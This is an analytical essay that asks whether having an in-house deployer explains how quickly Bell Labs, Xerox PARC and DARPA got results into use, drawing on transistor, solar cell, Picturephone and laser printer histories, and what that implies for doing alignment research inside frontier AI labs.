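# In-house deployers at Bell Labs, PARC and DARPA, and where alignment research should be done

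## The claim, its terms and the argument built on it

Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA are American research organisations whose work underlies most of modern computing and communications. AT&T, which held a near-monopoly on US telephone service, established Bell Labs in 1925 as its research and development arm. Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, lists the transistor, the Unix operating system and the cellular network among the lab's products, and puts its staff at about 25,000 in the early 1980s. Xerox, the copier company, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), PARC had about 350 staff in 1985, and its projects had no link to Xerox's products at the time. Researchers there built the Alto, an early personal computer, and the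 Ethernet office network.

The US government created DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. It has no labs, test facilities or production lines. In the National Research Council's *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005), Steve Welby, then deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, said that about 150 programme managers pay universities and companies to do research, and that the agency then tries to pass the results to the armed services. The US defence term for this handover is "transition".

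Bell Labs, PARC and DARPA are all mission labs, meaning research organisations that a parent body sets up to serve one of the parent's practical goals, such as running a telephone system or equipping a military. PARC fits this definition only loosely. Its goal was "the architecture of information", a phrase from a speech by Xerox's chairman, and the speechwriter later admitted that neither of them had a specific definition of it.

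Some of what Bell Labs, PARC and DARPA produced went into service within a few years. The claim is that having an in-house deployer explains this speed better than the quality of the research does. An in-house deployer is a body under the same owner as the researchers that can build a result into a working system or product. Quality means how sound, original and useful a result is, regardless of who owns or adopts it.

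Gertner, a historian of Bell Labs, comes closest to this claim in print. He suggests that the organisation's "ultimate secret" was its connection to a company that could move research into a huge manufacturing division, Western Electric, and from there into the AT&T network. He offers this tentatively, after several other reasons: an enormous budget, a monopoly that allowed decades of patience, shrewd hiring during the Depression, and the luck of working on electronics at the right moment. He is also explaining the Labs' success in general, not their speed. His own example, the cellular network, was first conceived in the late 1940s and had a trial in Chicago in the late 1970s. The claim about speed is more specific than his, so it needs its own evidence.

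Bell's engineers also made a version of this claim in *No. 4 ESS*, an account of a large electronic exchange that took seven years to introduce. They wrote that the system would have been difficult, if not impossible, without the integrated Bell System. By contrast, Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* gives most of the credit to the quality of the best specialists, the size of Bell Labs and the leadership of Mervin Kelly, who ran its research from 1936 and later became its president. The same article warns that people can cite Bell Labs in support of almost any view of how research should work.

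The question now applies to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Some of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train and deploy the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rest happens in independent groups, which are nonprofits, university teams and public institutes that deploy no frontier model. In the early 2010s, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, DeepMind could already offer people interested in alignment more resources, research time and prestige than universities could. If having a deployer in the same organization is what gets research used, that seems to be another reason for alignment researchers to join a frontier lab.

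### Lag

Lag is the time from the first working demonstration or public description of a result to its use, which can mean either first use or general use. First use is when someone other than its developers first uses the result for real work. General use is when the result has become a normal part of the systems it was meant for. The transistor reached first use long before general use.

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain had a transistor working at Bell Labs on 16 December 1947, according to Nokia's *The transistor*. The telephone network first used transistors in the card translator, a machine that chose routes for long-distance calls by shining light through punched metal cards onto transistor sensors. PBS's *The Point-Contact Transistor's (Only) Moment of Glory* (1999) dates Western Electric's first use of transistors in long-distance switching to 1952. A. E. Ritchie, writing in Bell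 Laboratories Record's *The Transistor* (1958), said the card translator had been in service for five years by June 1958, which suggests it started in 1953. An outside firm, Sonotone, began selling a transistor hearing aid in December 1952, and the Computer History Museum's *Amplifying History* calls it the first commercial product to contain a transistor. By any of these dates, the transistor was first used about five years after it was first made to work.

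General use took far longer. Kelly had hoped since before the war that semiconductors would replace the electromechanical relays in telephone exchanges, which were costly to maintain. By mid-1958 Bell had more than 100,000 telephones with transistor amplifiers in the field, mostly for people with impaired hearing. Ritchie still described the exchanges in service as machines of relays and crossbar switches. The Bell System's first commercial electronic exchange opened in Succasunna, New Jersey, on 30 May 1965, according to *Bell Laboratories Record* (1965). By September 1982 that model and its successor served nearly half of all Bell subscriber lines, according to *Stored Program Controlled Network* (1982).

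The lag was about five years, seventeen or almost thirty-five, depending on the milestone. Part of the later delay was due to the electronic exchange, a new system that needed much more than transistors. By the time a result is in general use, it has usually become a component of something else. Someone who compares the transistor's five years with another invention's thirty-five, without checking which milestone each figure refers to, will see a difference in speed that may not exist.

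Gertner explains that Bell Labs managers did not call something an innovation until the company had manufactured it and deployed it at scale. By that definition, a laboratory with a factory is bound to look more innovative than one without, whatever the merits of the research.

### Four relations to a customer

People say Bell Labs had a customer, DARPA has one and PARC lacked one. "Having a customer" here covers at least four different relationships, which may affect lag differently.

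The weakest sense of "in-house deployer" that still involves any use is the in-house user, someone in the research organisation who uses a result in daily work but cannot put it into a product. PARC had many such users. Its founders had vowed to build only systems engineered for 100 users. The first Alto ran in April 1973, and by the end of 1976 there were 200 in daily use. An Alto on the desk of a colleague who had no part in developing it counts as first use, so a laboratory can have a very short lag to first use even if its parent company sells nothing.

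An in-house deployer has the engineers, the factory or the live system needed to turn a result into something other people rely on. It can also refuse the result. A captive customer is a deployer that has little choice but to take what the lab supplies. This is a stronger condition than being in-house, because a product division may share an owner with the lab and still prefer its own designs or buy from outside.

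Some sponsors only pay for the research. A foundation that funds a university laboratory may care a great deal about the result but have nowhere to install it. Government departments can be in the same position. In *Getting the Most From New ARPAs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former Pentagon research director points out that the US Department of Energy has its own agency on the DARPA model but does not deliver electric power. Utilities and private industry outside the department do that.

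Bell Labs clearly had an in-house deployer, and perhaps a captive customer, since AT&T's monopoly left its network with little competition. Gertner writes that researchers knew the company would implement their ideas if the ideas passed muster, which leaves some room for refusal. PARC had many in-house users but only a nominal in-house deployer. Xerox owned factories and a sales force, but its managers were slow to use them even for the laser printer, which was close to the copier business.

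DARPA is the hardest of the three to classify. Universities and contractors do its research, and to them the agency is mainly a sponsor. But it belongs to the same department as the armed services, which buy technology. According to the former research director, officers serve at DARPA and return to their branch, and the services co-fund projects and often test the prototypes. Bonvillian and Van Atta add in *ARPA-E and DARPA* that the agency often relies on military procurement to create a first market for a new technology. The services are still free to decline what DARPA develops. Welby told the National Research Council workshop that their needs generally lead them to focus on the near term, and that DARPA picks research they are unlikely to support themselves. Provisionally, then, DARPA is a sponsor with a possible deployer in the same department.

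### The argument

With the terms fixed, the case for doing alignment research inside frontier labs runs as follows.

1. Bell Labs, PARC and DARPA put some of their results to use quickly.
2. How quickly depended more on the deployer than on the quality of the research.
3. That relation is causal, and it is not peculiar to monopolies or to hardware.
4. A frontier lab is a deployer of this kind for alignment research.
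5. Speed of use should weigh heavily in deciding where to do alignment research.

Therefore alignment work belongs inside frontier labs.

The word "some" makes premise 1 modest, but "quickly" is unclear without a milestone and a comparison. Five years to first use may be fast for a new electronic component and slow for software.

Premise 2 is harder to test than it looks because it is comparative. Testing it requires cases where different deployers received similar research, or where one deployer received research of differing quality. It also requires a measure of quality that does not depend on adoption, but historians mostly write about results that somebody adopted.

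Premise 3 requires ruling out common causes. A rich parent company can pay for both a factory and the best physicists, so the two can occur together even if only one of them shortens the lag. The premise also requires the lesson to hold despite two differences between the cases. AT&T was a monopoly, while frontier labs compete with one another. Transistors have to be made in a factory, but a training method is mostly code and written instructions, which cost almost nothing to copy.

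The reasoning behind premise 4 is that a frontier lab trains and owns the model its alignment researchers hope to improve. An independent group can publish a method, but someone at a lab must then decide to use it. The premise doesn't specify what kind of customer a frontier lab is for its own researchers. The lab could be an in-house deployer that turns down most of what they offer, or something closer to a captive customer, and the historical cases may support only one of these readings.

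Premise 5 is a value judgement, so people who agree about all the history can still disagree about it. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists making a responsible company more powerful as a possible benefit of joining a frontier lab. Among the reasons against, it notes that groups such as Apollo Research, METR and the public AI safety institutes do important work from outside by testing models for dangerous capabilities. The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that the labs' work as a whole is irresponsible and should not be happening. A reader who accepts that would not see faster use as a benefit. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* objects on more practical grounds that many safety problems appear only when an organisation uses a model in its own setting, which the main labs cannot reliably simulate.

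Even if we grant all five premises, the conclusion is weaker and more ambiguous than it sounds. A consideration can weigh heavily and still be outweighed by others. And "belongs inside" could be advice to one researcher choosing between two jobs, or a view about where the whole field should work. The advice could be right even if the view about the field is wrong, because the case for one more person inside may depend on how many remain outside.

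### The same team in two buildings

Suppose a team of eight in a university physics department had a new kind of amplifier that worked on the laboratory bench. They would publish, then wait for a manufacturer to notice. Once one did, its lawyers would spend some months on a licence, and its engineers would have to learn a fabrication process that depended mainly on the team's own knowledge and manual skill. The first samples would be wrong because nobody on the team would know what voltage a telephone exchange supplies or how many years a part must last there. If the scientists preferred to build the product themselves, they would lack the staff and facilities, as Invention & Technology says universities did in Kelly's day.

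Now move the eight people, their notebooks and the amplifier into a building beside a telephone-equipment factory with the same owner. Which delays disappear?

An in-house deployer doesn't have to find a manufacturer or get a licence, and mostly avoids being sent the wrong samples, because someone down the corridor knows the voltage. News also travels faster, as it did at Bell Labs. W. A. Depp and L. A. Meacham recalled in Bell Laboratories Record that circuit engineers there heard of the transistor within days of its discovery and started filling notebooks with possible uses. In about 1952, outside companies with licences from Western Electric got their eight-day course on how to make transistors.

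Other delays remain. The amplifier still has to work every time, for years, and cost less than the part it replaces. Depp and Meacham wrote that even the simplest Bell System applications took years, and that stringent performance and reliability requirements delayed large-scale use. The handover to the factory also remains. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* describes it as a problem even at Bell Labs, where Kelly tackled it by stationing laboratory engineers inside Western Electric plants.

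The move could even add a delay, because the factory's owner may also own many of the old amplifiers and be in no hurry to scrap them. At the university the team could have tried another manufacturer, but beside the factory they may need permission to do so.

The experiment holds the research fixed and varies the deployer, so it can show at most that the deployer matters. Establishing premise 2 also requires the reverse experiment, in which the factory stays the same but receives a worse amplifier. If that amplifier enters service nearly as soon, quality had little effect on the lag. If its use is delayed ten years while engineers try to make it reliable, quality had a large effect, even with the factory next door.

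## Bell Labs and the telephone system that used its work

Bell Labs is the closest real case to the eight physicists with a factory next door. AT&T owned the Labs jointly with Western Electric, its manufacturing company. Western Electric made the equipment for AT&T's local operating companies and its long-distance division, Long Lines. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that AT&T controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones in 1956, and that its operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric.

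Bell Labs had an in-house deployer, and the operating companies were nearly captive customers. They could not buy elsewhere, but they could keep using the equipment they already had.

### How a result reached the network

Mervin Kelly, then the Labs' executive vice president, explained the process to the Royal Society in London in 1950. He complained that Americans had heard so much about industrial research and mass production that they overlooked the steps in between. He called the whole chain "organized creative technology". Pierce (1975) quotes Kelly's account at length in *Mervin Joe Kelly*, a memoir of his former boss.

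The chain began with research and what Kelly called fundamental development, which meant learning enough about a new device to design with it. Neither had a schedule. After the invention of the transistor, Kelly immediately set up a fundamental development group so that the scientists could continue their research. Systems engineers then decided which new equipment was worth developing, what it had to do and what it could cost. Development engineers worked to that plan, on a schedule. They built a laboratory model, then a preproduction model that they tried out in the field, and finally a design for Western Electric to manufacture. The operating companies installed the finished equipment.

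The Bell System's operating companies and Long Lines paid for research and systems engineering, while Western Electric paid for the design and development of specific products. Bolter, McConnaughey and colleagues, in a chapter on telephone innovation, put the 1979 split at 40% and 60%, respectively. Telephone customers ultimately paid for all of it except the military work. Physics Today estimates that a few pennies of every dollar spent on toll calls went to research and development at the Labs and Western Electric.

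According to *Memories* (Noll, 2015), an account of working at Bell Labs in the 1960s, research took about 12% of the budget, and only 6% of the staff worked in the formal research area. For every dollar it spent on research, Bell Labs spent about seven on everything else, mostly development. A university team that moved to Bell Labs would have gained thousands of engineers whose job was to make other people's discoveries work, as well as a factory next door.

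Western Electric's share of the funding probably also helped designs reach production faster. By the time a design was finished, Western Electric had helped pay for it for years and was going to manufacture it. An outside manufacturer that reads about an amplifier in a journal has spent nothing on it, so it can ignore the design without wasting any money.

### Five delays

At least five things can delay putting research to use. The researchers may not know which problem needs solving, or they may solve it without anyone noticing. There may be no way to test the result under real conditions. The people with the authority to adopt it may hesitate, and a factory may be unable to make it in quantity. Bell Labs had some way of shortening each of these delays, though the evidence that it worked is better for some than for others.

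Systems engineers, who made up about a tenth of the scientific and technical staff, were largely responsible for finding problems to work on. Gilliam, in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, writes that they knew which parts of the telephone system wore out, what repairs cost and where a technical problem was holding up service. He imagines one of them noticing that Bell spends the equivalent of $1 billion a year maintaining telephone wire in certain climates, then taking the problem to the metallurgists. A metallurgist at a university might be able to solve it, but would never see the maintenance budget.

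Kelly created systems engineering as a separate department in 1948, after Bardeen and Brattain had made the transistor work, so the department can't be credited with everything the Labs had achieved by then. The function existed earlier, however. Pierce traces the department's roots to an AT&T group that moved to the Labs in 1934.

Researchers also found problems to work on by talking to people. When John Pierce joined in 1936, his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and then left him alone, which he later called close to cruel and unusual punishment. He learned from conversations that colleagues needed better tubes for amplifiers, and later for radar. During the war he often met people from Western Electric who would have to manufacture what the Labs devised. Gilliam quotes him as saying these contacts influenced what researchers worked on.

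The systems engineers also reduced the delay before anyone noticed a research result, because they had to follow the research as closely as the telephone plant. Someone whose job is to look for uses will generally find a result sooner than someone who happens to read the right journal. But Pierce warns that systems engineers easily go stale and lose their feel for research, manufacturing and operations.

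Researchers at the Labs also could not refuse a request for help from the applied staff or from another researcher, which Gilliam calls the one hard and fast rule. The rule probably helped most in the middle of the process, when a prototype failed for reasons that its designers didn't understand and they could turn to the researcher who did. At a university, that person could have declined because the problem was uninteresting or because term had started. The consultations also gave researchers ideas for new projects.

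The Labs could test new devices on the telephone network. Kelly held that people could not properly evaluate a device until they had put it into practical operation, and the preproduction model let the engineers do that before the design was final. An outside inventor would have needed AT&T's permission to connect anything. The Labs did not have to wait for access, but a field trial still takes time, and a company that expects its equipment to run for decades will want a long one.

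The systems engineers made the decision to adopt a design easier by setting technical and economic objectives before development began. A design that met those objectives had already answered most of the objections to it. Kelly's model case was the Nike anti-aircraft missile, which the Labs developed for the military. A preliminary study found that the necessary knowledge existed except in one area of radar, and the Labs did that research before starting the project. Kelly was defending his own system and gave no figures, but he said he knew of large military projects that had mixed exploration with development to save time and had lost time as a result.

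Even so, the telephone system did not adopt the lab's work automatically. Frederick Kappel, a former chairman of AT&T, recalled that Kelly was "always and forever pushing the operating management" and the heads of AT&T to get on with new things, which led to a lot of heated arguments. Kelly submitted his resignation twice because he thought AT&T was underfunding important work, and he got the money both times. That he had to push so much suggests the telephone system was not obliged to take whatever the lab supplied.

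The branch laboratories inside Western Electric's plants, which Kelly first outlined in 1943, shortened the delay in making things at scale. The research staff seem to have picked up the habit of thinking about manufacture too. In the early 1950s the chemist Morris Tanenbaum's job was to find a better material for transistors than germanium, which was rare and worked poorly at high temperatures. On 17 March 1955 he got a silicon transistor to work. Gertner, who saw the notebook, reports that Tanenbaum wrote "It should be a cinch to make" that night.

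### Being needed

Gertner calls the Labs' structure its "ultimate secret", and thinks the most important part of it may be that researchers knew they were working for a real system. One of his examples is the sheathing that kept marine worms from chewing through undersea cables. Pierce had made a similar point long before, when he was asked what made Bell Labs a success. He said of its people: "Someone depended on them for something, and was anxious to get it."

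Pierce could compare the Labs with Caltech, where he taught after retiring. He said nobody at Caltech could tell a professor what to do, but nobody in any deep sense cared what the professor was doing either. He thought a research institute with no ties to teaching, manufacturing or operations was a "terribly sterile idea".

This is one man's experience, and it's mostly about motivation, but it suggests a difficulty for premise 2, which says that the deployer mattered more than the quality of the research. Usefulness is part of quality, so if the telephone system steered Pierce towards tubes that people needed, it improved the research before there was anything to deploy. Some of the apparent effect of good research would then be an effect of the deployer, and dividing the credit between the two would be partly arbitrary. We could still measure lag, which is how long a finished result waited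 to be deployed.

### Four results and their dates

The obvious test is to look at particular results and see how long they took. Here are four, including one failure.

| Result | Working device or public description | First use | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic cable sheathing | June 1950, for a lead and polyethylene sheath | No firm date | Large savings on cable |
| Silicon solar cell | 1954 | October 1955, in a trial on a rural telephone line | Satellites from March 1958 |
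| Transistor | December 1947 | 1952 or 1953 in the network; December 1952 in a hearing aid | First commercial electronic exchange in May 1965 |
| Picturephone | 1960s | Service offered in 1970 | Commercial failure |

The sheathing is the least glamorous of these examples and perhaps the best illustration of Gertner's point. *Modified tape armor and Lepeth sheath cable* (Royal, 1950) described a new covering that Bell expected to protect buried cable better and at less cost. Gilliam repeats a Bell executive's boast that a plastic sheath saved more than the Labs' whole research budget for the decade in which its chemists developed it. The executive may have meant a different sheath from Royal's, and neither account dates the first installation. The case shows how much a modest result can be worth to an organisation that owns a great deal of cable, but we can't tell from it whether Bell was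 quick to use the result.

Bell was quick to try the solar cell on a telephone line, at Americus, Georgia, about a year after inventing it in 1954. Watzinger and colleagues give that date for the invention, although they also describe an older Bell patent, Russell Ohl's "Light Sensitive Device", as the original solar cell patent. The cells were too expensive for ordinary lines, and their best-known early use was on Vanguard 1, a satellite that the US Navy's research laboratory built. Having an in-house deployer made it easy for Bell to find out that the cell didn't suit the telephone network, but the users who could afford it were elsewhere.

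The transistor is a harder case for the claim. Gertner says it went into hearing aids first, and into military equipment and the telephone network afterwards. The dates are too close to be sure of the order. But even if the network was first, an outside company was selling a transistor product within about a year of AT&T using transistors in its network. If an in-house deployer were the main cause of a short lag to first use, AT&T would probably have had a bigger head start.

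There are two replies to this. First, hearing aids were an easier job, because a failed hearing aid affects one customer, while a fault in a long-distance exchange can interrupt a great many calls. Second, Bell gave the outsiders a lot of help. In April 1952, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a Bell symposium on how the technology worked and visited Western Electric's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Thirty companies then took licences, paying $25,000 each in advance.

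Both replies seem right to me as far as they go, but the second one concedes quite a lot.

It implies that an inventor who teaches outsiders and licenses them on standard terms can get a result into use about as fast as an inventor with a factory.

The in-house deployer should have had the advantage in bringing the transistor into general use, but this happened slowly. PBS (1999) says in a profile of Kelly that transistors became standard in telephone service during his presidency, from 1951 to 1959. That may be true of amplifiers, but not of the exchanges. Replacing the exchanges meant designing a new kind and then retiring a huge amount of working equipment. Because the Bell System owned all of that equipment, it had the power to replace everything but also a reason to do so slowly.

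Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and camera, comes close to the reverse experiment, in which the factory stays the same but receives a worse amplifier. Bolter and colleagues list the service as available in 1970, within about a decade of the 1960s design that Gertner calls too expensive and clunky for its day. The Labs could develop it, Western Electric could build it and the operating companies could offer it without persuading anyone outside AT&T that people wanted one, but customers did not buy it.

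Picturephone supports premise 2 in one way, since a weak product reached first use about as quickly as a very good one. But this also makes the arrangement harder to recommend, because a short lag can mean that nobody stopped a bad idea. The failure also shows that AT&T, which could put transistors into an exchange without asking its subscribers, couldn't make them pay for video calls. Whether Picturephone reached general use depended on how useful it was to them.

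These four cases are ones that historians remember, so they are not a representative sample. They leave out the results that Bell Labs produced but AT&T never used.

### What happened when the patents opened

A federal investigation in 1934 reported that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using only 4,225 of the inventions they covered. Some of the rest were presumably worthless, and companies also hold patents just to keep competitors away. But some might have been useful to others, who gained access to Bell's patents through a legal settlement in 1956.

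The US government had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The settlement, a consent decree of 24 January 1956, left the Bell System intact. In return, Bell had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all US patents in force. More than half had their main application outside telecommunications.

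Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether other companies invented more once they could build on Bell's work for free. They counted later patents that cited a Bell patent. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, they matched each Bell patent with patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. Their main comparison has 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 others. The Bell patents were all published before 1949, so the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent.

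From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups at nearly the same rate. In 1955 they began citing the Bell patents more often. That was a year before the decree, but Bell had proposed the licensing terms in 1954 and the press reported on the negotiations in May 1955. The researchers estimate that from 1955 to 1960 an average Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies without the decree. It received about 0.02 more, a rise of 17%.

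The increase came mainly from young, small companies and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%, against about 6% for everyone else. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements, did not cite them more than before. This makes it less likely that citations rose simply because Bell's fields became popular in 1955.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, another paper on the same decree, estimates that citations rose by 7%. It attributes the rise to young and small firms in fields where Bell did not remain commercially active.

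There was no detectable rise in telecommunications itself. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in the journal version of the study, again found a lasting increase only outside that sector. Their preferred explanation is that outsiders could now make telephone equipment under Bell's patents but had hardly anyone to sell it to, because the operating companies still bought from Western Electric. Another possible explanation, more favorable to the in-house deployer, is that Bell had already developed the telephone uses of its patents so thoroughly that outsiders had little to add.

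The breakup of the Bell System in 1984 supports their reading. It separated the local operating companies from Western Electric and let them buy from anyone. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, report that Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% compared with similar technologies. Bell's patenting fell by about 24%, though its number of top inventions did not. Many companies found new ideas in telephony as soon as they had a chance of selling them, which would be hard to explain if Bell had already exhausted the useful ones.

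Neither study measures lag, because a citation shows that someone built a new invention on an old one, not that anybody used either. The two studies do show that Bell's arrangement had drawbacks that a history of its successes will miss. Because the Labs and the telephone company were under the same ownership, the Labs' researchers had a ready customer that was closed to everyone else. The telephone company also had little reason to develop uses for the Labs' results outside telephony. After 1956 it was not allowed to, so when work on Unix began in 1969, it was at a company that could not go into the computer business.

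The transistor is again a special case, because Bell began licensing it on standard terms in 1952, while the lawsuit was still going on. Watzinger and colleagues found that citations to transistor patents started to rise in 1953 and did not jump again in 1956, when the royalties fell to zero. They warn against taking their 52% estimate of the increase at face value, since no other patents are really comparable. But the timing suggests that outside companies needed access and instruction more than a lower price. The researchers also think Bell would probably have been less generous without the Department of Justice's lawsuit, which would mean the suit contributed to the hearing aid.

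### Money, patience and hiring

Anyone who wants to credit the in-house deployer with Bell's record has to deal with three other things that made the Labs unusual.

The first is money. Pierce thought that steady income from a telephone service was far better for research than the fluctuating sales of an ordinary manufacturer. Regulators set AT&T's prices to allow it a return on its investment, which gave it little reason to cut research. This income paid for the systems engineers, the field trials and the branch laboratories, so it at least partly explains why the path from research to use was short. Its effect is also nearly impossible to separate from that of the deployer, because the same monopoly supplied the money and kept the operating companies buying from Western Electric.

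The breakup might have separated the effect of Bell's funding from the effect of its captive local companies. Noll studied the breakup for the National Science Foundation a few years later and concluded that funding and staffing for research and development had held up well. For a short time, the Labs' successors had much of the old money but no captive local companies. If Bell had been fast because its local companies were captive, new technology should have reached the network more slowly after 1984.

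Bolter and colleagues write that before the breakup, the gap between what was technically possible and what customers could get was sometimes more than a decade. Independent telephone companies offered telephones in colours other than black in 1926, and Bell followed in 1955. The gap had narrowed by the late 1980s, and they give competition much of the credit. Digital equipment had also made new services easier to add, so competition may not deserve all of it. But their account fits badly with the idea that a captive customer shortens the lag to general use, since a company can also delay a service when its customers cannot leave.

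AT&T's patience let engineers work on a difficult idea for decades. Cellular telephony took about three decades to go from a first proposal to a trial. Patience helps explain why Bell Labs finished projects that other companies would have abandoned, but it is a poor explanation of speed, because a company under no pressure may well take longer than it needs to.

Hiring is the strongest rival explanation for Bell Labs' success. Invention & Technology names the University of Chicago as an early source of the Labs' talent. The physicists Robert Millikan and Albert Michelson trained many PhDs there who later joined the Bell System, including Kelly and the Labs' first president, Frank Jewett. During the Depression, when few universities or companies could afford to recruit, Kelly hired William Shockley after a single conversation at MIT. Alfred MacRae, a former director at the Labs, writes in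 his foreword to Noll's book that talented people with excellent support were the primary reason for the Labs' success.

That explains well why Bell Labs had a transistor to deploy. It explains less well why the transistor, the solar cell and Picturephone fared differently afterwards, since the same organisation produced all three with the same hiring standards. Still, the deployer can't have been enough by itself. Telephone companies in other countries also had networks and engineers to run them, but no transistor of their own to install. Gertner points out that they did not fund comparable work on solid-state materials or the mathematics of communication, and that nothing forced Kelly's generation at Bell Labs to invest so heavily in the unknown. John Mayo, a later president of the Labs, told him that one can only speculate about why it did.

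## Xerox PARC and a parent company that sold little of its work

At Bell Labs, the money, the talent and the deployer all depended on the same monopoly, so it is hard to tell which of them got results into use. They are a little easier to separate at PARC. Through the 1970s it had one parent, a generous budget and largely the same researchers, but its inventions had to pass through different parts of Xerox. The copier business was large, profitable and well placed to build and sell a printer. Xerox had much less in place for computers. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) recounts that Xerox bought a computer manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems, in 1969 and shut it down in 1975. If the deployer matters more than the quality of the research, PARC's printer should have reached customers sooner than its computer.

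This is only roughly a controlled comparison, because a printer and a computer are different things to build and a handful of inventions is a small sample. But the quality of the ideas is less of a problem here than usual. The laser printer, Ethernet and the graphical interface all ended up in offices everywhere, so a bad idea can't explain a delay at Xerox.

### A hundred users

Alan Kay, whose group developed the programming language Smalltalk, explained the founders' rule about 100 users to IEEE Spectrum. If PARC built a shared computer, it had to support 100 users. If PARC designed a programming language, 100 people had to be able to program in it without constant help. If it designed a personal computer, PARC had to be able to build 100 of them. Some researchers disliked the rule because they thought people building things weren't doing research.

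The rule made researchers do some of a development department's usual work, such as making a system reliable enough for people who hadn't designed it. It also gave them users almost immediately. Chuck Thacker and Ed McCreight began building the Alto on 22 November 1972, after a Xerox executive insisted that a major hardware system would take 18 months and Thacker bet that he could do it in three. The first machine ran a little over four months later, and soon there weren't enough for everyone who wanted one. Researchers helped assemble more in their spare time. Ron Rider, an engineer, got his Alto by going round the laboratories and collecting parts that people owed him.

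Software spread even faster. In early 1975 Dan Ingalls showed the rest of PARC a routine called Bitblt, which copies a block of an image from one part of a computer's memory to another and makes overlapping windows much easier to draw. Colleagues asked for the code, and within two months people all over PARC were using it, with no product division involved.

PARC's users also rejected some of what was built there. While Thacker and McCreight were designing the Alto, another group was building Polos, which divided office work among 12 minicomputers, each handling a task such as editing or filing. By the time Polos worked, Altos had spread through the building, and PARC abandoned Polos. The Alto had the advantage of being there first, but quality still seems to have decided which system people used, since both had the same potential users in the same building and the Alto suited them better.

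The users couldn't sell anything. PARC proposed a mass-produced version of the Alto, the Alto III, but Xerox turned it down on 18 August 1976. About 200 Altos were then in use at PARC and other Xerox divisions. Until that year, Xerox had no organisation for turning PARC's prototypes into products. Warren Teitelman, a PARC researcher, admitted that he and his colleagues had taken a detached view and assumed somebody would pick up the technology.

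The Alto's users at PARC could find faults in it, ask for improvements and show visitors that it worked, but somebody else had to set a price, pay for a production line and send out repair staff. An alignment team whose colleagues rely on its software every day is in the same position as the Alto's designers until somebody builds that software into a product.

According to Kay, the refusal also hurt the research. He had expected PARC to use up its Altos in about three years and replace them with machines ten times faster, but there was no capital to do so. The researchers kept working with the Altos and put their effort into turning old projects into products. A Xerox development organisation was supposed to build the faster machine, the Dorado, for its own products, but it changed its plans. The researchers had to build the Dorado themselves, and it did not appear until 1979.

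### The laser printer

The laser printer had a much better chance of being sold than the Alto, since it was a copier with a different light source. A copier shines light on a page and focuses the reflection onto a charged drum, and toner sticks to the parts that the light did not reach. According to the Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers*, Gary Starkweather, who worked for Xerox in Webster, New York, realised in 1967 that a computer could use a laser to draw the page on the drum instead.

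In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Gary Starkweather* (2010), Starkweather explains how his laser printer worked. A spinning mirror with many flat faces swept the laser beam across the drum, while a modulator switched the beam on and off millions of times a second to make the dots. If one face tilted very slightly, its line landed in the wrong place. A mirror precise enough to prevent this could cost $15,000 to $20,000. Starkweather found that a cylindrical lens costing about $10 bent the stray beams back onto the line.

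Starkweather's boss thought the laser printer project was stupid, told him to stop, and threatened to lay off the people working for him if he didn't. Rider, who later worked on the printer, recalls in Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ronald Rider* (2023) that some others at Xerox predicted the laser would ruin the drum, which turned out to be false. Starkweather (1997), in *Birth of the laser print*, says Xerox had already invested in 700 printers of an older design and people feared that his would replace them. Customers kept the older printers even after the laser printer came out.

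Starkweather read about PARC in the company newspaper and flew out to present his idea for a printer. The researchers there were planning a computer that drew everything on its screen as dots, and they had no good way to print the result. His boss forbade him to transfer. Starkweather appealed to a senior vice president, George White, and said he would take the printer to PARC or to another company. He moved in January 1971 and had the printer making marks on paper by the end of that year.

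The next step was a character generator, the electronics that turned text into dots fast enough to print a page a second. Rider began designing one in the summer of 1972 and built two. A Xerox product group had already decided to make a computer printer and wanted the second. It sent an engineer from Pasadena, who corrected its wiring each time Rider found a mistake in the first. By about 1973 the researchers were working alongside a product group, much as Bell Labs did with Western Electric.

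The combination of laser printer, character generator, Alto and Ethernet was called EARS, and IEEE Spectrum dates its first printed documents to 1973. Rider remembers that people used it little until PARC moved into a new building. He first dated the move to 1974, then accepted a document's date of 1976. More than 100 people came to depend on EARS. Starkweather thinks this did more than anything else to persuade visiting executives, who could see that PARC's staff used the printer for their own work and not just for demonstrations.

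Xerox turned down at least one early chance to sell the laser printer. According to IEEE Spectrum, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, asked for bids on five laser printers in 1972, but Jack Goldman, Xerox's head of research, couldn't get permission to bid. The executive in charge, whose background was in accounting and finance, worried that Xerox might lose $150,000 over the life of the contract if the printers broke down as often as copiers. Early evidence suggested that printing caused far less wear. Starkweather places Livermore's interest several years later and remembers Xerox refusing an offer of $100,000 per printer, at least six times what each would have cost to make. The two accounts may describe separate approaches.

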